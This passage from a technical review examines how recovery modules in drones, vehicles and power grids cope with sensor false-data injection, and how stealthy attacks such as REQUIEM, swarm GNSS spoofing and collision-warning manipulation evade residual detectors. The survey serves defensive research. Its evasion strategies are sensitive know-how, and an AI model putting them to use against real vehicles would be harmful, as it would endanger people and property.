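$$e_k = A^N \delta_{k-N} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{i-1} v_{k-i}$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the starting record and $v$ is the disturbance at each step, such as wind. The matrix that predicts the motion also carries the error forward. For a drone's position and velocity along one axis, with steps of length $\Delta t$, a simple model gives

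$$A^N \begin{pmatrix} \delta_p \\ \delta_v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_p + N\Delta t\,\delta_v \\ \delta_v \end{pmatrix}$$

An error in the starting velocity causes a position error that grows with time, whereas an error in the starting position stays the same size. If the recorded velocity is wrong by 0.2 metres per second, the estimated position will be wrong by 3 metres after 15 seconds. Those 15 seconds might consist of 5 seconds to bring the stored state up to the present and 10 seconds of continued flight.

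An error in tilt is worse, because even one degree throws off the estimate of the drone's horizontal acceleration by about 0.17 m/s². Over the same 15 seconds, that produces a position error of about 19 metres, ignoring air resistance. Live gyroscope and accelerometer readings would normally keep the tilt error small, so a recovery module does better if it can continue using them.

Errors in the starting record matter less in other systems. The state of the Lego vehicle was the difference between its two wheel speeds, and in Kong and colleagues' model, any such difference quickly dies away by itself. An error in the starting record would shrink about 4,000-fold during the one second that the buffer covered. The vehicle could have started from a badly wrong record and recovered almost as well, so its success is very little evidence about the effects of contamination.

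In the motor simulations, the system could also start from a much older record when the disturbances averaged close to zero, because random pushes largely cancel while a steady push in one direction adds up. An attacker can't control disturbances such as wind, but can wait until it is windy to attack.

### Forecasting with a neural network

The calculation above needs the matrices $A$ and $B$. *Recovery-by-Learning* (Akowuah, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) avoids them by training a neural network to forecast the missing readings. The network needs a sequence of past data, so the paper adds a second window to the protocol. New readings wait in a detection window, as before, and then move into a logging window that holds the last $p$ accepted readings.

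If the detection window is 5 seconds and an attack began 8 seconds ago, the newest 3 seconds of data in the logging window would be false. The older data would still be clean, which is better than relying on a single bad record if the network gives the older data enough weight, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The network is LSTNet, an existing design that combines a convolutional part for short patterns, a recurrent part for longer ones and a simple linear part. Its inputs are stored readings from sensors that correlate strongly with the one it replaces. In a car, for example, vehicle speed correlates strongly with engine speed and wheel speed but hardly at all with the outside temperature. The network outputs a predicted reading, which goes to the ordinary controller in place of the false one.

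Akowuah and colleagues trained one network on public recordings of more than 40 sensor signals from three people driving the same car, and another on logs from a simulated rover. On data held back from training, the predictions followed the real readings closely and the average error was near zero. They tested only the rover's network under attack. Sixty seconds into a drive, the speed sensor began to report 4 metres per second less than the true speed, and the rover accelerated from 5 to about 9 metres per second. Once the network's predictions replaced the sensor readings, the rover slowed to 5 again.

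The team tested one attack on one sensor, in simulation. The threat model assumes a working detector and excludes compromise of the controller, actuators, network or stored readings. The team also compared six history lengths, from 28 to 188 readings, and found no steady trend in the error. They did not report how accuracy falls as the last trusted reading gets older, which matters more for recovery because an attacker can choose how long the attack lasts.

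Another gap in the design is that the network, as Akowuah and colleagues formulate it, forecasts from sensor readings alone, whereas the calculation by Kong and colleagues also uses the commands. The controller opened the throttle while the rover's sensor read low, and a model that includes the throttle can estimate the resulting increase in speed. A forecast from readings taken before the attack would tend to give the speed the rover would have had without the attack.

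In the rover test this did no lasting harm, probably because a vehicle's speed returns to normal when its throttle does. A drone's position doesn't correct itself this way. If a network predicted the drone's position from sensor readings alone, it would miss the distance the drone covered between the start of the attack and the alarm.

### States outside the training data

An attacker can also exploit gaps in the training data. The car network's test data came from the same set of recordings as its training data, so the good result shows that it can predict ordinary driving. Recovery often has to start in conditions that will be rare in recordings of normal operation, such as a skid or the steep tilt of a drone whose gyroscope is under attack.

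A network will produce a number even in a state outside its training data, usually with no sign that it is extrapolating. Equations of motion, particularly linear ones, can also be wrong in such a state, but an engineer can often tell from the equations where they stop being valid. *VIMU* (2025) attributes the growing interest in physics-based methods for robotic vehicles partly to the methods being explainable and partly to their needing little computing power.

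An attacker can make the forecast unreliable without knowing the network's parameters, by pushing the vehicle into unusual motion before the alarm. This alone doesn't let the attacker choose what the forecast will be. None of the rover or car experiments measured the effect, so its size is unknown.

### Generating or cleaning the readings

Besides forecasting, recovery can use a generative model, as Vatanparvar and colleagues proposed for battery systems. A generative model learns what normal data look like as a whole and can then produce plausible values where a reading is missing or false. But if the remaining readings fit several battery states, the model may fill the gap with values from the wrong state.

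*Un-Rocking Drones* describes UnRocker, a 2023 system that keeps using the attacked sensor. It defends the inertial measurement unit, the chip that contains a drone's gyroscope and accelerometer. Loud sound at the right frequency makes the tiny mechanical parts in this chip resonate, which produces false readings. The drone's low-pass filter should remove such rapid vibration. But the drone samples the sensor at slightly uneven intervals, which spreads the false signal into frequencies that the filter lets through.

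UnRocker treats the part of an attack that gets through as noise. It uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that estimates a clean signal from a corrupted one, and needs no other sensor. Because the network keeps receiving new data, it avoids the error that builds up over a long prediction, but the attacker still controls part of its input throughout recovery. The network may also fail to remove kinds of noise it was not trained on.

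### Finding the attacked sensors

Because predictions get worse with time, a recovery module should give up as few live sensors as possible. To do that, it needs to know which sensors are under attack and since when. If it removes the wrong sensor, the false data stay in the loop and the system loses a good source. If it gets the start time wrong, the reconstruction begins from a contaminated record.

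DeLorean checks for two successive large changes using a factor graph, a diagram that splits one large probability calculation into small functions, here one for each physical quantity. Dash and colleagues call this causal analysis, but each function outputs only 1 or 0, so the method is closer to a threshold rule than the name suggests.

Across all experiments, DeLorean recovered the vehicle in 93% of cases, meaning that the vehicle neither crashed nor stalled and ended less than 10 metres from its destination. In simulation, the recovery rate was 100% with up to three of the five sensor types under attack, 88% with four and 82% with all five. The older controller that discards every sensor also recovered 82% with all five under attack, as expected, because diagnosis then has no unaffected sensors to keep in use. With a single sensor under attack, DeLorean made missions 2.4% longer and the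 older controller made them 14.5% longer.

The experiments assumed that an attacker's transmitters reach 200 metres and that nothing stands in the vehicle's way. A transmitter that follows the drone would force the reconstruction to run longer. Ending 9 metres off target is less acceptable next to a building than over an empty field.

Diagnosis can also stop a false alarm from triggering recovery. In moderate wind, the detectors behind three simpler diagnosis methods raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of simulated flights, and those methods started an unnecessary recovery each time. DeLorean started unnecessary recoveries in 5% of flights. The test did not include an attacker trying to satisfy both the detector and the diagnosis.

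Slow attacks are a problem for this diagnosis. On one of the real drones, it registered a change in horizontal position only if the change exceeded 3.4 metres on one axis or 5.1 metres on the other. An attacker who shifts the GPS position by centimetres at a time produces no such jump. DeLorean does not estimate when the attack started either, and relies on the length of its recording window to exclude the attack. Lu and colleagues mention one method that estimates the start time with an attention mechanism, a part of a neural network that learns which stretches of its input matter most.

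### Testing a sensor by moving the vehicle

A diagnosis method can also collect its own evidence. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) presents LASE-AD, which maintains a probability of attack for each sensor. LASE-AD uses a map of which sensors contribute to which parts of the state estimate. For example, when the detector raises an alarm about velocity, LASE-AD raises the probability for every sensor that contributes to velocity, allowing for false alarms and missed attacks. It switches off sensors whose probability of attack gets too high, then recomputes the state without them, starting from a stored estimate.

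If the probability for a sensor is in an uncertain range, LASE-AD can issue a command chosen to settle the question. It computes two state estimates, one with the doubtful sensor and one without, and predicts the next reading under each. The gap between the two predictions is

$$\Delta r = F + Gu$$

where $F$ is the gap that would exist anyway and $G$ describes how far the command $u$ widens it. LASE-AD picks the command that makes the predictions easiest to tell apart, provided the system would stay safe whichever estimate is right. The next reading then favours one of them. This works only in systems where a command has different effects in different states. Otherwise $G$ is zero and no command can reveal anything.

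Andersson and Dán tested LASE-AD on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial unit as sensors. They ran each attack scenario 50 times and counted a failure whenever the pole fell. All five comparison methods failed in every run of the longer attacks. One of them relied on prediction alone after the alarm, and it failed even though it received a signal from the simulation when the attack ended. LASE-AD failed less often than the comparison methods in every scenario, and the version that could issue test commands did best.

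Prediction looks worse on the pole than it would on many vehicles because the pole is unstable. A small error in its angle grows exponentially, so a method without live readings is unlikely to succeed. A drone's position error grows more slowly. The runs lasted 10 seconds, and the attacks added constant values to the readings and did not adapt to the diagnosis. The team also used simulated attacks of fixed size to tune the version that issues test commands. They leave real vehicles to future work.

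In one scenario, attacks overlapped on the encoder and the inertial unit, which both contribute to the velocity estimate. After the encoder attack stopped, the version without test commands kept treating the encoder as compromised for about a second because the inertial unit was still causing alarms. An attacker might use this delay to keep a healthy sensor switched off. Test commands shortened the delay, but recovery still depended on stored data. If the attack began before the oldest data in LASE-AD's buffer, the estimate from which it recomputes is already contaminated.

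### An attack on the stored states

Dash and colleagues did attack their own store. They had set DeLorean's recording windows to between 15 and 18.5 seconds, long enough for their detector to catch the slowest persistent attack they had tried within a single window. They then flew a simulated drone against three attacks designed to get around this:

| False data | Effect on the stored states | Recovery |
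|---|---|---|
| Random | None, because the alarm came within one window | Succeeded |
| Gradually increasing | Contaminated, with the drone 3.28 m off its path | Succeeded |
| Intermittent | Contaminated, with the drone 2.1 m off its path | Succeeded |

They conclude that DeLorean tolerates this contamination because it is negligible. That is fair for errors of 2 or 3 metres when the success threshold is 10 metres. However, they describe only one experiment for each attack and did not search for the false data that would do the most damage before the alarm.

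The timing of the gradual attack points to a weakness in DeLorean's windows. The attack began at 10 seconds and set off the alarm at 25, so it went undetected for slightly less than this drone's 15.5-second window, yet it still contaminated the stored data. The windows follow one another from the start of the mission, so the first would have closed at 15.5 seconds, more than five seconds into the attack, without an alarm. DeLorean discards only the window in which the alarm sounds, so it would have kept the contaminated data from the first. Starting from a record one full window older than the alarm, at 9.5 seconds, would have avoided the contamination in this case, but the model would then have had to predict 15.5 seconds of flight instead of 9.5.

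This experiment is a direct attack on the data that a recovery module uses to reconstruct the state. However, DeLorean's module uses equations of motion with coefficients fitted to flight data, not a neural network. Akowuah and colleagues excluded attacks on their network and its stored readings. It is unclear whether anyone has published a direct attack on a learned reconstruction model.

The nearest evidence comes from the concealment attacks by Erba and colleagues, which fooled trained detectors built from the same families of network as UnRocker and Recovery-by-Learning. Those attacks only had to make false data look normal, which would be enough to get a false reading past such a detector and into the stored data. Steering the forecast towards a chosen value is harder, and Erba and colleagues didn't attempt it in their detector experiments.

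## Misleading estimators that still read live sensors

Predictions alone get less accurate over time, so recovery methods keep using live sensors that are still trusted. An attacker who can reach one of those sensors may be able to mislead the estimator. Most published attacks of this kind target conventional filters, including some that use neural networks to compute the false readings. Attacks on trained estimators are rarer and mainly involve camera navigation and power grids.

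### How a filter weighs its readings, and what training replaces

After each prediction, a Kalman filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new readings:

$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + L_t\,\bigl(y_t - h(\hat{x}_{t|t-1})\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t|t-1}$ is the prediction, $y_t$ is the readings, and $h$ is the function that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The bracketed term is the residual, and the gain $L_t$ sets how far the estimate moves.

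The filter computes the gain from the likely error of its prediction and the known noise of the sensors. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error. But the calculation doesn't account for deliberately falsified sensor readings.

Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues (2021), in *KalmanNet*, kept the Kalman filter's cycle of prediction and correction but used a recurrent neural network to compute the gain, because engineers often know a system's dynamics only partly. The network's inputs are the residuals and recent changes in the readings and estimates. Training rewards an accurate final estimate without specifying the right gain. Unlike in a linear Kalman filter, the readings influence the gain, so false readings might make the network rely more on the sensor that produced them. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026)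 explains that KalmanNet also doesn't carry forward the uncertainty of its estimate. Many detectors need that uncertainty to judge whether a residual is unusually large, so a designer would have to get it elsewhere.

A network can also replace the motion model. Learned inertial odometry takes a short stretch of accelerometer and gyroscope readings and estimates how far the vehicle has moved. *MosaicIMU* (2026) describes a design in which the network also outputs its uncertainty, and an extended Kalman filter uses both the estimate and the uncertainty. *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) uses such a network to recover from faults. The robot's camera and lidar output fine-tunes the network while those sensors work, and the network takes over when heavy smoke blocks them.

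In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) train a single neural network to convert power measurements directly into a power grid's voltages and phase angles. The conventional method has to solve an optimisation problem for every new set of measurements.

### How many false sensors an estimator can correct

There is a limit to the number of false sensors that any of these estimators can correct. It goes back to Fawzi and colleagues' *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), which treats linear systems. With $p$ sensors, the largest number of corrupted ones that an estimator can correct is

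$$q_{max} = \lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives two out of five sensors, but only one out of four. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that the limit stays the same if the attacker switches between sensors over time.

The reason is much like majority voting. Suppose five sensors measure a car's position, and three report 0 metres while two report 10. If at most two can be false, the car is at 0, but if three can be false, it could be at either position. In general, $q$ errors are correctable only if any two states produce different readings in more than $2q$ sensors. Otherwise the attacker can falsify half of the sensors that differ, making the readings fit both states equally well.

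The formula gives the best case, in which any difference in the state changes the readings of enough sensors. A drone may have five types of sensor, but often only the GPS measures horizontal position. If the drone were 15 metres further east, its gyroscope, accelerometer and barometer would read the same. The number of correctable errors is therefore zero for horizontal position.

Training doesn't remove this limit, because the readings fit both states. A network can choose the state that resembles its training data, but this is a guess based on what usually happens, and an attacker can exploit it. DeLorean recovered most simulated vehicles with four of five sensor types under attack, but it relied on states stored earlier and didn't have to correct the false readings.

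### Large errors with normal residuals

A stealthy attacker wants the largest possible estimation error without an alarm:

$$\max_{a}\ \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(g_t > \eta) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a$ is the false data added to the readings, $g_t$ is the detector's score, $\eta$ is its alarm threshold, and $\epsilon$ is a false-alarm rate low enough to pass as normal.

*Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple attack for linear systems. The attacker replaces each sensor reading with the filter's prediction plus ordinary noise, so the residual looks normal and the filter makes no useful correction. The physics of the system then determines whether an error in the estimate grows without limit, as with the balancing pole, or dies away, as in the Lego vehicle.

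An attacker can cause arbitrarily large errors in a Kalman filter's estimate only if the system is unstable and the attacker controls every sensor that registers a particular growing motion. The error therefore stays limited if each growing motion appears in at least one sensor that the attacker doesn't control.

Drones and cars have nonlinear dynamics, so the detector catches attacks designed for a linear model once the vehicle moves far from the conditions where the model holds. Khazraei and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks to generate the false data, using a loss that combines the estimation error with the detector's residual. Training requires a copy of the filter, or a record of its values, but not the vehicle's equations of motion. During the attack, one network receives the current readings and the filter's previous estimate, while the other receives only the readings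 and has to rely on its memory in place of the estimate.

The team tested both networks on an inverted pendulum, a self-driving car and a drone. With long enough training, the network that had access to the filter's estimate did only slightly better on average, so hiding this estimate from an attacker gives little protection. In the driving simulator CARLA, networks trained on a simple path also worked on more complex ones.

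The false data in these attacks can grow without limit while the residual stays small. Robustness tests in machine learning usually allow only small changes to each input, so a trained estimator could pass them and still be vulnerable to an attack that builds up over a minute.

### A learned copy of a drone's filter

In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) attacked the extended Kalman filter of the PX4 autopilot. Their attack, REQUIEM, assumes that malicious software on the drone can watch the estimator's inputs and outputs and change the satellite-navigation readings of position and velocity before they reach the estimator. The attacker doesn't know the estimator's code and can't alter it.

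The attacker first trains a neural network to imitate the estimator. In simulation, the team trained this network on data from 12 recorded missions, expanding 2,275 samples to 79,625 by adding random noise. They then trained a second network, the spoofer, against this copy. One version of the spoofer makes the residual as small as possible, so that the filter stops correcting and the drone drifts with its own momentum. The other pushes the drone in a chosen direction, which leaves a somewhat larger residual.

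The team flew each version ten times on three simulated missions and compared two detectors. PX4's own detector scales the residual by its expected spread. The stricter one raises an alarm when a residual falls outside roughly the middle 95% of those in normal flight, which would be too tight for practical use. The table gives the average largest deviation before an alarm.

| Mission | Spoofer | PX4's detector | Stricter detector | Did the stricter detector raise an alarm? |
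|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | No correction | 110.6 m | 77.1 m | In at least one flight |
| Circle | Chosen direction | 23.8 m | 23.8 m | Never |
| Triangle | No correction | 3.6 m | 3.6 m | Never |
| Triangle | Chosen direction | 11.1 m | 11.1 m | Never |
| Hover | No correction | 50.6 m | 17.7 m | In at least one flight |
| Hover | Chosen direction | 289.3 m | 9.5 m | In at least one flight |

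PX4's detector never raised an alarm, even for the simple attacks the team tried, such as a constant offset or a slow ramp. The stricter detector stopped the simple attacks before they moved the drone more than about 0.1 metres, so learning mattered most against that detector. The simple attacks were deliberately small, at about 1 metre or 1 metre per second, so we can't tell from this comparison how a larger or longer ramp would have done.

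For tests on a real drone, the team trained the networks on about an hour of recorded flights, without being able to query the estimator. The drone flew indoors and got its position from a motion-capture system instead of satellites. It drifted about a metre and came close to the safety net before the team cut the motors. The spoofer ran inside the autopilot's estimator module, so these flights tested the false data but not how an attacker would deliver it to the estimator.

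The team also tested REQUIEM on SAVIOR, the detector that had limited Dash and colleagues' attack to half the usual deviation. SAVIOR's code was written for a discontinued drone, and the adapted version was unstable and raised alarms during ordinary take-offs. In a low hover, the attack produced up to 2.5 metres more estimation error than the worst normal flight without exceeding the threshold. This suggests that a better physical model doesn't stop a learned attack, but the result is weak evidence about the original SAVIOR because the adapted version malfunctioned.

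The attack may be detectable, because the residuals were smaller than in normal flight during part of the SAVIOR test. Neither detector in the PX4 experiments checks for unusually small residuals. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to power grids, using missing noise to detect attacks generated by neural networks. An attacker who knows about such a check could add the noise back, as the linear attack by Khazraei and colleagues already does.

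REQUIEM is a learned attack on a conventional filter, so it doesn't show that trained estimators are vulnerable. But they would probably be no harder to copy. The method needs a target whose output changes gradually with its input, and neural networks can usually imitate one another.

### Planning ahead against a collision warning

An attacker can also mislead a filter without any learning. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, attacked a filter that tracks the car ahead by combining camera and radar measurements. The attacker knows the filter's parameters but can change only the camera's measurements. The system shows a red light when the car ahead is getting closer and its estimated distance falls below

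$$d^* = 1.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{0.8\,g}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². At 10 metres per second, this is about 25 metres.

The attacker may want to suppress the red light before a crash, or to turn it on when the road is clear so that the driver brakes and is hit from behind. Until the chosen moment, the light should behave as it would without the attack. At each step, the attack software predicts the coming measurements, plans the smallest changes that would work, applies only the first, and then plans again.

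In CARLA, 25 steps (1.25 seconds) of preparation were enough to produce the wrong light, but the attack failed without preparation. Each false measurement moves the estimate only part of the way, but the filter carries the shift forward, so several small shifts can add up to an error too large for a single measurement to cause.

The radar was uncompromised throughout but didn't prevent the attack. This is consistent with the limit on correctable sensors. The filter receives four measurements from the camera and four from the radar, and even an ideal estimator could correct at most three false ones. A Kalman filter corrects none and averages the false measurements in with the rest.

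### Accuracy against robustness

A designer could instead choose the gain with the worst false data in mind. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, worked out what this costs in a linear system. They write the estimate as a matrix $L$ multiplied by all the readings $Y$, and choose $L$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|x - L(Y + \delta)\|^2\Bigr]$$

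where $\delta$ is the most damaging false data of total size $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the result is the ordinary Kalman filter. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives a filter that withstands false data better but is less accurate when nobody is attacking.

The cost depends on observability, meaning how strongly the state shows up in the readings. Suppose a sensor reports $y = cx$. To recover $x$, the estimator divides the reading by $c$. If $c$ is 1, a false reading of 0.1 causes an error of 0.1, but if $c$ is 0.1, the same false reading causes an error of 1. For a system with many states that change over time, the observability Gramian plays the role of $c^2$:

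$$W = \sum_{t} (A^t)^{T} C^{T} C A^t$$

$A$ describes the motion and $C$ the sensors. The quantity $x^{T}Wx$ is the total squared size of the readings that a starting state $x$ would produce without noise. Zhang and colleagues show that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is worse in systems where observability is uniformly low.

Each sensor adds a non-negative contribution to $W$, so switching off a distrusted sensor during recovery can only reduce observability. The estimator must then rely more on the remaining sensors, and an attacker who reaches one of them may get a larger error from the same amount of false data. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence for recovery.

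The analysis covers linear systems and an attacker who is limited in the size of the false data but doesn't need to avoid detection. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, add the detector and choose gains that make the least detectable attacks easier to notice. At the moment an attack begins, the ordinary Kalman filter is already the best choice, whichever sensors the attacker controls. For later stages, they compute other gains by optimisation. KalmanNet is trained only for accuracy, so its training doesn't favour gains that resist attacks or make them easier to detect.

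### Attacks on trained estimators

Nobody appears to have published an attack on learned inertial odometry or on learned Kalman filters such as KalmanNet. Attackers can, however, falsify the inputs to learned inertial odometry. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks that use sound to make inertial sensors resonate and attacks that use remote electromagnetic interference to corrupt the link between the sensor and the flight controller.

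The damage from a false sensor signal depends on which other sensors the estimator reads. *Siren Song* (2025) tested ORB-SLAM3, a conventional system that tracks motion with a camera and an inertial sensor. Constant accelerometer errors of 2.1 and 4.1 m/s² put the final position off by about 1.1 and 1.8 metres, respectively. Without correction, the smaller error would put the position off by more than 100 metres within ten seconds, so the genuine camera images prevented most of the damage. Learned inertial odometry takes over when the camera and lidar have failed, so it may have no other sensor to limit the error. A network trained on normal motion might filter out some false signals, but this is untested.

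The evidence on cameras is more direct. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, attacked a system that builds a map while tracking its own position in it. A trained network picks out distinctive points in each image, and conventional software computes the camera's motion from them. The attacker can alter the images before they reach the network but doesn't know the network. The team computed the alterations on an unrelated image classifier and applied them to recorded indoor sequences:

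| Sequence | Frames lost without attack | Medium attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning in a room | 0% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Moving through a room | 0% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Mostly floor | 14.0% | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| Desk | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Desk, faster movement | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.0% |

The scene mattered as much as the strength of the attack. Gkeka and colleagues attribute the robustness of the desk sequences to small movements and the number of objects in view. A bare floor gives the network few visual features to use, which is a problem for a drone that finds its position by looking down at one.

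A wrong position that looks valid is more dangerous than a lost frame, which is a visible failure that could trigger a fallback. In the second room sequence, the medium attack raised the average position error from 0.16 to 0.63 metres, although part of this came from lost frames, for which the team used the last known position. Altering only 39% of the frames, chosen because the previous frame had taken unusually long to process, had almost the same effect.

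This attacker needs access to the digital images, but other attacks alter the scene itself. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) placed symmetrical patterns in the background to mislead networks that estimate a camera's position and orientation, including networks whose internals the attacker didn't know. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studied networks that find a robot's location by matching its view to stored images, and used a separate attack detector to limit the harm. A drone that has lost GPS could use any of these networks to find its position, although none of them was part of a recovery module.

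Falas and colleagues tested their grid estimator on a standard 118-node model grid. The attacker knows the grid's equations and falsifies power measurements in a zone of 10 to 16 nodes so that they describe a different but physically possible state. The attack must keep the residuals within their normal range and, in a stricter version, also reproduce their usual pattern.

The network learned from 14,822 attack-free snapshots, with a penalty for states that violate the laws of power flow. During training, it adjusts the balance between matching the data and obeying the physics. Under the looser attack, its average error was 0.0040, compared with 0.0140 for an earlier network with a fixed balance. Under the stricter attack, the errors were 0.0068 and 0.0451. (These figures average voltage and angle errors over all 118 nodes, so the errors inside the attacked zone were probably larger.)

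That is a clear improvement, but the attacker maximised the distortion of the grid's apparent state without using the network's parameters or outputs. This may be why the stricter attack, which should have been the weaker one, did more damage to both networks. The experiment shows how well the network handles false data designed to mislead a conventional estimator. An adaptive attacker would instead search for the data that this network handles worst.

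### Position references that the attacker cannot shift

A group of drones can check its GPS positions by measuring the distances between its members by radio. If a spoofer shifts one drone's reported position, the distances no longer fit. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated a spoofer who shifts every drone's position by the same slowly growing amount $b$. The distances then stay exactly as they were:

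$$\|(x_i + b) - (x_j + b)\| = \|x_i - x_j\|$$

A published detector that relies on these distances flagged 1.7% of the attacks, which is below its false-alarm rate of 5%. In a simulation of eight drones running the ArduPilot autopilot, the spoofer moved the whole swarm about 10 metres in each of 20 runs without setting off any built-in alarms. A separate monitor that examined each drone's residuals detected ramps of this kind in all its test runs, but an alarm doesn't give the drones their correct positions.

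The drones can recover their positions only if some of them have a reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known locations. Park and Yoo's method computes the shape of the swarm from the measured distances, then fits this shape to the reference positions to locate every drone. When four of the eight drones had references, the median position error of the other four was 0.39 metres.

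If up to $f$ references may be false, the method needs at least $\max(2f+1,\ f+3)$ references in total. The first term keeps the false references in the minority, as the limit on correctable sensors requires. The second ensures that at least three references are true, and these must not lie on a line if they are to fix the swarm's orientation. In simulation, the recovery error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the references were false and 2.27 metres when half were false.

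References can drift even when they are not under attack, and this drift can mask a slow attack. If the references drift by 1 centimetre per second and the attack begins a quarter of the way through an 80-second flight, a simple detector misses steady shifts of up to about 4 centimetres per second, which add up to as much as 2.4 metres by the end. A detector that looks for a sudden change in the drift does better, unless the attack and the drift begin together and look the same.

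All these results come from simulation, and Park and Yoo assume the attacker can't interfere with the distance measurements, the honest references or the communication between drones. Their landmark camera used colour recognition and geometry, with no trained network. It was accurate to about 6 centimetres within roughly 4 metres of coverage and failed beyond that.

The references also have to be independent, because errors that affected many of them at once made the detector miss most attacks. This is a particular concern for trained references. If every drone recognised its landmarks with the same network, one misleading pattern on the ground could shift the position estimates of all the drones that saw it, and a majority vote among them would confirm the wrong position.

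## Learned recovery controllers and the attacks they were tested on

Even with a correct state estimate, a drone needs a controller to bring it back to its path. Five prominent designs use a trained network for this: Learn-to-Recover (2020), PID-Piper (2021), Learn-to-Respond (2023), SpecGuard (2024) and ARMOR (2025). Tests of these systems are more direct evidence than attacks on similar components, because the attacked vehicle has the learned module on board. In nearly all of these tests, however, the researchers chose the false readings in advance and did not search for the ones the learned controller would handle worst.

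### Corrections to an existing controller

Learn-to-Recover (Fei et al., 2020) adds a reinforcement-learning policy to a drone's existing flight control. During a fault or attack, the policy computes corrective commands to keep the drone in the air. In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues object that training the policy requires representative examples of faults and attacks, which are hard to obtain. They also claim that the policy can't stop a gyroscope attack from making the drone lose altitude, so the drone would eventually crash.

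A later test only partly supports this. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) flew a simulated drone in a circle at 30 metres, with Learn-to-Recover as its recovery controller. When false gyroscope readings sent the drone into a nosedive, the policy stopped the fall at 15 metres and kept flying at that height. This prevented a crash but left the drone 10 metres below its mission's minimum altitude. Under GPS spoofing, the drone also stayed in the air but left its permitted area.

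Stealthy attacks did more damage. In the 2024 comparison, only 17% of missions under stealthy attack ended with the vehicle within 5 metres of its destination. Members of the same research group had already argued, without testing it, that such attacks would get past Learn-to-Recover's threshold. The result supports their argument, but the group has a competing system.

### A network that imitates the autopilot

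Most drones use a PID controller, which computes commands from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It handles transient disturbances such as wind and noise well, but overreacts to readings that are systematically false. In one test flight, GPS spoofing produced position errors of at most 0.2 metres, yet the drone's roll angle swung between −10 and 20 degrees.

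PID-Piper runs a second controller, a recurrent network, alongside the vehicle's PID controller. The network takes the target and the vehicle's current state and predicts the angles and rotation rates that the PID controller would command in attack-free flight. The team trained it on 24 attack-free missions per vehicle and held back another six for testing. They removed the inputs that fluctuate most when other inputs change, such as raw GPS values, velocity and acceleration, which left 24 of the original 44 inputs. In a flight under attack, the PID controller's roll angle was wrong by 8.1 degrees on average. The network's was wrong by 5.9 degrees with all 44 inputs and by 0.9 degrees with the reduced set.

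The network is used for both detection and recovery. A cumulative-sum detector adds up the disagreement between the network and the PID controller. The network takes over when the sum passes a threshold, and the PID controller resumes when the disagreement falls back to near zero.

PID-Piper's network keeps receiving position estimates affected by the spoofed GPS, whereas DeLorean identifies the sensor under attack and removes it. PID-Piper relies on the network having learned to give less weight to inputs that change abruptly. If the false readings persisted, they would soon fill the network's memory and no longer look abrupt. The threat model avoids this problem by excluding attacks that are both drastic and persistent.

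In simulation, Dash and colleagues ran 30 missions with large errors in the GPS or gyroscope readings. PID-Piper brought the vehicle within 10 metres of its destination in 25 of them (83%) and never crashed. The team also tested an earlier method, which they rebuilt because its code wasn't public. That method replaces sensor readings with a linear model's predictions. It succeeded in 4 missions and crashed or stalled in 11. On two real drones and a rover, PID-Piper's success rate was about 87%. Most failures came from attacks late in a mission, which left too little time to correct the course.

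PID-Piper started recovery unnecessarily in 3 of 30 attack-free missions. The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero because all three missions still reached their destination. These unnecessary activations are still relevant to attacks that aim to force the system into recovery.

### Stealthy attacks on PID-Piper

The stealthy tests come closer to an attack on the recovery module. In simulated straight flights of 50 to 5,000 metres, each system received the largest false data value that would escape its detector. PID-Piper's deviation stayed below 10 metres even on the longest flight, while two older systems with windowed detectors strayed by more than 140 metres. SAVIOR, which like PID-Piper uses no windows, strayed by 70 metres because its threshold was 60 degrees, compared with about 18 for PID-Piper.

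The attacker in this test knows the threshold, so the test is a partial exception to the assumption that nobody attacks the recovery module. But the attacker adapts only the size of the false data and doesn't search for a pattern of readings that would mislead the network. Such a pattern might move both controllers in the same wrong direction, and they would still agree. A cumulative sum also doesn't count disagreement below its allowance, so the 10-metre figure holds for this attack but isn't a general limit.

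The test is also weak evidence of how well the network flies, because the PID controller keeps control throughout if the attack stays below the threshold. PID-Piper's 100% success rate under stealthy attack therefore measures the performance of its alarm.

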